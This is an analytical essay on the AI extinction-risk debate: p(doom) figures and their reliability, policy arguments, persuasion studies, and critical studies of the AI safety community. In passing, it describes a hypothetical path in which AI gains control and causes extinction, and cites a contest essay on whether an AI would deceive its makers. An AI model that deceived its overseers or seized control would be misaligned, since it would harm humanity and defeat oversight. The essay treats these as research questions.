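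Reviewers disagreed sharply. *Publishers Weekly* treated the book as an urgent warning that people should take seriously. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker argued that it had no scientific case for its claims and that such alarm helps AI companies by exaggerating what their products can do. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, was closer to the authors' community and objected more specifically to the book's claim that humanity will get only one try at controlling a superhuman AI. She pointed out that this claim depends on a sudden jump in ability, a premise that Hanson and Christiano had disputed and for which the book barely argues.

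### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post's views with those of similar resignations. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's warning on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days.

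Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his shares, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Leaving before then is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but expected competition to push it that way.

Coxon's most alarming claim was that the people building AI think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance "within the next decade" and his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Despite the similar wording, Coxon's period ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036.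 Hubinger had also worked at MIRI, so his estimate is not an independent check on the community's view.

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than the people who resigned before him. By September most Americans opposed new data centres, so a warning about AI companies found a receptive audience. He also suggests an explanation that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is almost useless for judging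 the danger.

### What p(doom) leaves out

"p(doom)" began as half-joking shorthand among LessWrong users and AI researchers. By 2023, interviewers were asking company heads and public officials for theirs. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15% and presented this as optimistic. Coxon told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" because serious people in the industry openly say they mean extinction.

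But they don't all mean extinction, and they seldom say by when. The table shows five figures as they reached the public.

| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, as Lichtenberg reports it | 10–20% | catastrophe | none | none |
| Khan | 15% | "doom" | none | none |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none |
| Kestin and Soares's audience, before the talk | median 50% | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none | companies go largely unimpeded |
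| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | median 0.38% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | none |

The deadline alone can change a figure greatly. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would become about 54% by 2100. Adding a condition can matter as much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anybody will build superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do. That person's p(doom) is 10%, but the same beliefs give an answer of 20% if the interviewer asks what happens once superintelligence exists.

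Even a well-defined p(doom) is very sensitive to the judgements behind it. One way to estimate it is to multiply the probabilities of the steps along one route to disaster, such as the plot of *AI 2027*. Suppose there are six steps: somebody builds AI far more capable than people, its makers let it pursue goals in the world, its goals conflict with human interests, nobody corrects this in time, the AI gains control, and it causes extinction. The table shows the result when every step has the same probability.

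| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 11.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% |

If one person assigns a 70% probability to each of six steps and another assigns 80%, multiplying the steps gives them final estimates of 12% and 26%. Few people can tell a 70% chance from an 80% chance when predicting the behaviour of a machine that doesn't exist.

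Bates's contest essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, treats the chance of each step as uncertain. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he warns that averages are misleading here and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Suppose, for example, that each of the six chances is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others. The average risk is then 1.6%, which matches Bates's figure by coincidence, but the median is only 0.4%, because a few combinations with many high values pull the average up.

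That result depends heavily on the six chances being independent. If they are equally likely to be all 20% or all 80%, the average risk is 13%, although the average estimate for each step is unchanged. Linked chances may be more realistic for some of the steps. For example, if AI turns out to be hard to understand, people will find it harder both to give it the right goals and to notice when they have failed.

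### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They start from the principle that a government should give people a reason they could accept when it restricts their freedom. A forecaster can offer three kinds of reason for a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them can justify an estimate for extinction from AI.

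Forecasters of AI risk lack a record of similar events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents, and changing the comparison group might move the estimate by 20%. People have compared AI to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal contrasts AI with terrorism, which has caused enough deaths to establish a trend. A trend line for deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI rather than the technology people fear.

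A forecast can also rest on a reliable theory. Scientists have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can count thousands of small impacts, extrapolate to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts, such as Cotra's, to predict AI development from the brain's computing power, but note that these don't address loss of control.

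Narayanan and Kapoor last consider the forecaster's own record, and point out that ordinary scores hardly punish people who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster ahead.

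Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If those questions all concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. That project would be large but possible, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. They are still right that skill at forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI, and in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no link to estimates of extinction.

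They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also favors higher estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score that later forecasts can't offset. They leave aside reasons why the numbers might be too low because, they argue, people who want to restrict AI have to justify their estimates and their opponents don't.

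Forecasters reply that refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid having one. Suppose a government values each of 340 million lives at $10 million, and a proposed safety rule would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Counting only those lives, the rule is worth its cost if

p × 0.1 × 340 million × $10 million > $100 billion

which is true whenever p is above about 0.03%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that, whether or not anybody says so. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast by a host who is worried about AI, puts the reply more rudely and accuses the two of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

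The reply is correct about decisions, but it doesn't make any particular number more reliable. The calculation also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that when the stakes are this high, even a tiny probability can justify almost any expense, so the decision rests on a guess. The assumption that a policy "removes a tenth of the risk" is as much a guess as p. A reader of their essay added that scientists can say what an asteroid would do if nobody tried to stop it, but it is unclear what AI development without safety work would look like, because making an AI do what its users want is part of making it a good product. That leaves no clear baseline to compare a policy with.

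Their own advice has a similar weakness, because their claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk is itself a judgement about probabilities. Another reader asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader suggested that the policies should also help if the risk is high. They do think governments can use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record.

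Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking for more than one number. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The probability is 1/3 if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, but that figure alone doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

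To apply the method to AI, an expert divides 100% among certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Someone who answers 25%, 75% and 0% has a p(doom) of 25%. So does someone who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, because that person's limited evidence still favours safety by three to one. A government might act on the first answer but fund research in response to the second. Asking for all three numbers would have made it harder to mistake Khan's 15% for a measurement, although Lohn's method wouldn't remove the need to choose a policy, and an expert could invent three numbers as easily as one.

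### What happens to people who hear the argument

The most direct test of a rationalist speaker's effect on a live audience comes from the Harvard event of March 2026. Soares presented the case in his book for about 13 minutes. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

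Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two adjacent ones (40–60% and 60–80%), so the 20-point rise is a move of one range. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

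People who knew less about the subject moved further.

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, familiarity made no clear difference to people's estimates. Afterwards, more familiar people tended to give lower estimates. The experts may have found the counterarguments more persuasive, or they may have already heard everything in the talk. Only two experts changed their answers, too few to show which explanation is right.

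Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. It compares the hypothesis that people who change their minds are equally likely to go up or down with the hypothesis that 29 out of 35 go up, which is the proportion observed. Because they chose the second hypothesis to fit the data, the ratio overstates the evidence. It also doesn't show why answers rose. The study had no control group that heard a different talk or no talk, so the rise could reflect good arguments, a skilled speaker or a wish to give the expected answer. The second survey came straight after the event, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

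The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure. They interpret newcomers' increased confidence in their answers as a sign that their beliefs had genuinely changed, but people can also become more confident after hearing a persuasive case for something false.

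A common complaint about such talks and articles is that fear of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three larger online experiments with 10,800 participants. They assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they read, people remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

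The experiments are better evidence than the Harvard study because the researchers decided what each participant read, and they count against the simplest version of the complaint. But reading a few headlines is very different from following years of news coverage. The experiments also measured people's concern, which may not be limited, and did not measure how journalists divide their limited space or politicians their limited time.

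In polls, many people agree with a mild warning. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, compared with 93% of the people waiting to hear Soares. None of these figures measures p(doom), because someone can agree that preventing extinction should be a priority without thinking extinction is likely.

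The national polls that Lichtenberg cites from the time of Coxon's post don't measure fear of extinction either. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of Americans said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices.

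## Ethnographic and critical studies of the community

Several social scientists have studied who funds the people who brought AI risk to the public, where these people meet and how they decide what to believe. Most of the scholars are critics, and many work in AI ethics, a field concerned with harm that AI already does, such as through biased hiring software. They usually write about "AI safety", a larger group that also includes effective altruists and researchers at AI companies, so not all their findings apply to the rationalists.

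### A field seen through its documents

The most detailed study is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding AI safety work through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had been meeting people from this small, close community since graduate school at Berkeley, and wanted to see how sudden wealth would affect it. In episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, she recalls that the team started with the fund and the kinds of people doing AI safety work, and also looked at career advice.

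Ahmed and colleagues call this group an "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The usual definition is narrower. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), which applies the term to AI researchers who campaign on subjects such as military AI, reserves it for "professionals with recognised expertise and competence in a particular domain". The definition Ahmed and colleagues use does not require recognised expertise, so it suits a group whose expertise is disputed. The label is also not a criticism, since it would fit any group with shared values and methods, including particle physicists.

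The study examines four ways the community forms and spreads its ideas: online platforms, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The online platforms include web forums such as LessWrong and career advice from 80,000 Hours, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are and lists jobs that address them. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, an essay on a forum might win a prize and then be read by next year's students. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. The student notices only later how far one community has shaped these decisions and is now shaping public debate.

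Documents are good evidence of what a community offers newcomers but poor evidence of what newcomers come to believe. Ahmed has met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Some computer science professors took FTX money to get a semester off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Starting from one funder also makes the researchers more likely to find a well-connected network.

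The study also lacks a comparison group. Most young disciplines have fellowships, prizes and a short list of books that everybody has read, so it is hard to tell which of these findings are specific to AI safety. Ahmed partly conceded this when she told Overthink that the community had created its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, and was using them as such institutions were designed to be used.

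Interviews can fill some of the gap. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the same team was also studying the daily work of people in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", which counts against the cruder theory that they are selling something.

### Forecasting as a social practice

Ahmed and colleagues treat forecasting as a way to hold the community together as well as to predict AI. Timelines could do this by giving members a question that everyone can answer, and a newcomer who learns to answer it in probabilities has learned how the community talks about AI. The answers also affect what people do. Somebody who expects human-level AI in three years has a reason to change career now and skip the slower parts of academic life. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*,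 Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, describes how someone expecting a takeoff within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." The notes to the podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe the community as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

Forecasts can also bring authority outside the community. Ahmed complains that the community's polling organisations produce statistics about how many people think AI will kill everyone, then send them to journalists and policymakers. The habit of asking for such numbers has spread. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his AI forums for their p(doom).

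The evidence that forecasting produces shared belief is much weaker. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the norms that forecasters share, such as putting probabilities on their beliefs and being willing to revise them. It contrasts forecasters with prediction-market enthusiasts, who rely on the profit motive instead. Both sets of norms concern method, and people who share a method can still disagree enormously about the answer. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's whole approach to timelines was worthless, and for years the typical LessWrong reader expected a singularity around 2080.

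Sharing a method doesn't protect forecasters from the influence of their friends. A person whose colleagues all put the risk between 10% and 50% will probably find an estimate of 0.1% eccentric, however carefully they think about it. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, as one would expect of people who mostly talk to those who agree with them.

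The prize competitions are a useful test of whether a funder wants only agreement, because such a funder would not pay for dissent. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six entries that might influence its views on AI, according to the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page on an effective altruism site. It gave one of its two $50,000 first prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI, good or bad, within thirty years. The other went to an argument that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun people's control of them. A second prize went to an essay that put the chance that an AI would deceive its makers by default below 1%. The foundation also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the 2022 tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

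The community pays people to disagree with it, which counts against describing it as a closed circle. But the foundation chose the questions and judged the answers, so someone who rejects such probabilities altogether, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, would have had trouble taking part on those terms.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more sweeping criticism. Torres spent ten years in the circles the two describe. In 2023 the two coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* page spells out as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect and want a technological singularity. Cosmists hope that humanity will merge with its technology and spread through space. Longtermists think that improving the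 far future is one of the most important things anybody can do.

Gebru and Torres set out their history of these movements in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the same issue of First Monday as Ahmed's study. It begins with the eugenicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists preferred genetic engineering and other technologies that individuals would choose for themselves, which Gebru and Torres call a second wave of eugenics. The Extropians were the most enthusiastic group of these transhumanists, and the remaining movements grew up around many of the same people. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited the eugenicists' ideas about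 intelligence and IQ, and came to see superhuman AI as the route to utopia or, if it goes wrong, to extinction.

Torres told Hendrix that this history explains the AI companies better than greed does. The profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested billions, but DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI before there was much money in it, because they had absorbed the idea that it would be the most important event in history. Torres also acknowledged that many employees of these companies reject the ideology or have never heard of it.

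Parts of this history are well documented. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came out of the Extropians' mailing list, and DeepMind's founders met an early investor around a Singularity Summit. Torres goes much further and claims that hardly anyone would be discussing AGI today without these movements. But the founders of AI research were already hoping for general machine intelligence in the 1950s. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener, who belonged to none of the seven movements, warning in 1960 of "the dominance of the machine". Somebody would probably have tried to build general machine intelligence anyway, though perhaps later.

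Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. The movements it covers disagree about a great deal. The Extropians wanted every technology as soon as possible, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop large training runs, by airstrike if necessary. Fewer than a third of LessWrong's users called themselves effective altruists when the site asked them. Torres replies that even the most extreme pessimists want superhuman AI eventually and only think that humanity isn't ready. That similarity is real, but politicians most need to know whether a person wants to build AI or ban it, and the label doesn't predict that.

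Another common reply is that the thesis relies on guilt by association. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and his eugenics does not discredit them. An idea's origins matter when current arguments still depend on an assumption inherited from them. A likely example is the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. The equations for an intelligence explosion use one symbol, I, for all of an AI's abilities, and could mislead badly if those abilities improve at very different rates. This is a fair objection to the theory of takeoff, and critics can make and test it without mentioning eugenics.

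Torres's point about vocabulary is more useful for reading public commentary. Most people who hear of an "existential catastrophe" think only of everyone dying, but Bostrom's term also covers survival without further progress. Torres is right that this can mislead, as with Bostrom's early figure of at least 25%. But the criticism doesn't apply to the tournament's extinction estimates, because those were about nearly everyone dying.

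### Work outside the universities

A less ideological complaint is that the community publishes mostly for itself. Transformer, a news site about AI, describes researchers who train, find funding and publish within their own circle, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Krueger, who suggested the one-sentence format for the 2023 statement on extinction, once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy and didn't want to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing the field's methods.

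The concentration of funding adds to the problem. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the site discloses. Much of the evidence about AI forecasting comes from people it has supported. Cotra worked there when she wrote her report, and in December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's results haven't been favorable to its funder, but because the field has so few sources of money, it has to rely heavily on the funder's integrity.

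Defenders reply that universities could have studied the subject but mostly neglected it. Until recently, most academics considered it "very fringe", according to Krueger, and one Harvard researcher compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Defenders also consider academic publishing too slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Hobbhahn of Apollo Research likens to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked reviewers have started using chatbots to write their reviews.

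The forums' record on criticism is better than the complaint suggests. Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute became one of LessWrong's most popular posts. Garfinkel's detailed critique of Yudkowsky and titotal's of the AI 2027 model were also public, so their targets could reply. Open criticism can be slow, however. Nobody caught the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study of old predictions for about three years. Forum readers also mostly catch the mistakes that their training equips them to notice, and an outsider with different training might have questioned Cotra's comparison of kidneys with dialysis machines much earlier.

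Several readers of Transformer's article thought it was out of date. They pointed out that most graduates of MATS, a leading training programme in AI safety, publish at a main conference, and that the British government's AI institute had tried hard to involve academics. One doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. These readers chose to write in, and some work in the field, but the question about universities is a good one.

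Ahmed's critics could make the same charge against her study, which appeared in a special issue on power and AI edited by the social scientists Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. In their *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can publish in mainstream computer science. They told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere, that earlier reviewers had found some of them too negative or too general, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work in a deliberately "supportive" process. LessWrong's users give much the same reason for avoiding journals. Neither group can claim that hostile outsiders checked its work, though that doesn't make either group wrong.

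Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how well the field checks its own work. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine seriously discussed their own limits, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common. The test is harsh, though, because replications usually come after a paper is published, if at all, so the paper can rarely cite them. One person did all the coding, and the pilot included no ordinary machine learning papers for comparison. The nine discussions of limits are consistent with a community that values admitting uncertainty, although Navaie notes that this standard was easy to meet.

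### The split between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025) used network analysis to measure insularity on a much larger scale. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by vocabulary, and mapped who had written with whom. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. When they removed the 300 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.5%.

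Roytburg and Miller found a separation between safety and ethics researchers, but safety researchers were not consistently the more insular group. In the network of authors, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were within their own field, against 68.2% for ethics researchers. In a second network, which linked papers that had authors in common, safety was less insular, at 46.5% against 61.6%. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that drew on both fields' vocabularies. The study counted only conference papers, so it didn't measure LessWrong or the other forums.

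In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers. They found that safety research grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Direct harm to society came up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none focused on it. Silva and Oduro draw on Gebru and Torres to argue that this neglect comes from the field's roots in eugenics.

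Their numbers don't establish that cause. Each paper could go into only one category, and their definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper about racial bias would normally count as ethics however much its authors cared about safety. Race was also neglected well beyond AI safety. Only about one paper in 600 at the general machine learning and language conferences focused on it. At that rate, about four of the safety papers would focus on race, which isn't far from none.

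The result might be quite different under another definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is safety research, which would include most work on bias. They argue that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less and to work across disciplines less often. But many of the obstacles people described were mundane, such as a lack of time, money or participants. A co-authorship map could not have revealed these obstacles, which make an ideological explanation for the divide between safety and ethics researchers less necessary. The study probably understates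 that divide, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring the two sides together.

### Origin, interest and truth

Critics of the rationalists often confuse three questions: where an idea came from, who gains from it, and whether it is true. Textual genealogy, which uses shared wording, citations and old mailing lists, can show that an argument passed from the Extropians to Yudkowsky and on to Bostrom, but not why anyone believed it. Funding records show who gains, and co-author maps show who works with whom. Interviews can reveal people's motives as they understand them. Because these methods don't examine AI itself, they can't determine whether it is dangerous.

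Studies of the community can still affect how much weight to give someone's opinion. Suppose a person gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and then learns that a respected researcher is very worried. If such a researcher is three times as likely to be worried when the danger is real as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to 25%. The person then learns that the researcher's friends, employer and funder all share the worry, so the researcher might well have been worried even if the danger weren't real. If that cuts the ratio from three to 1.5, the estimate should be 14%. If it cuts the ratio to one, the researcher's worry is not evidence either way, and the estimate should return to 10% but not fall below it.

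Critics who ask who gains from warnings about AI risk also get less clear answers than they expect. AI companies may benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful. Yet Ahmed says that the people who want to stop AI development are not particularly well funded, and a ban would ruin the companies that supposedly profit from their warnings. Ethics researchers compete with safety researchers for grants and politicians' time, so if having an interest were enough to refute a claim, their claims would be refuted too.

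The critics have also made forecasts, though without probabilities. In May 2024 Metcalf told Hendrix that the future of AI would be "much more mundane" than the utopians imagine, limited by business practices and the needs of the market. That prediction has no deadline, so nobody can score it. Ahmed wondered that spring what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when that time was up, which will be in 2027 at the earliest.
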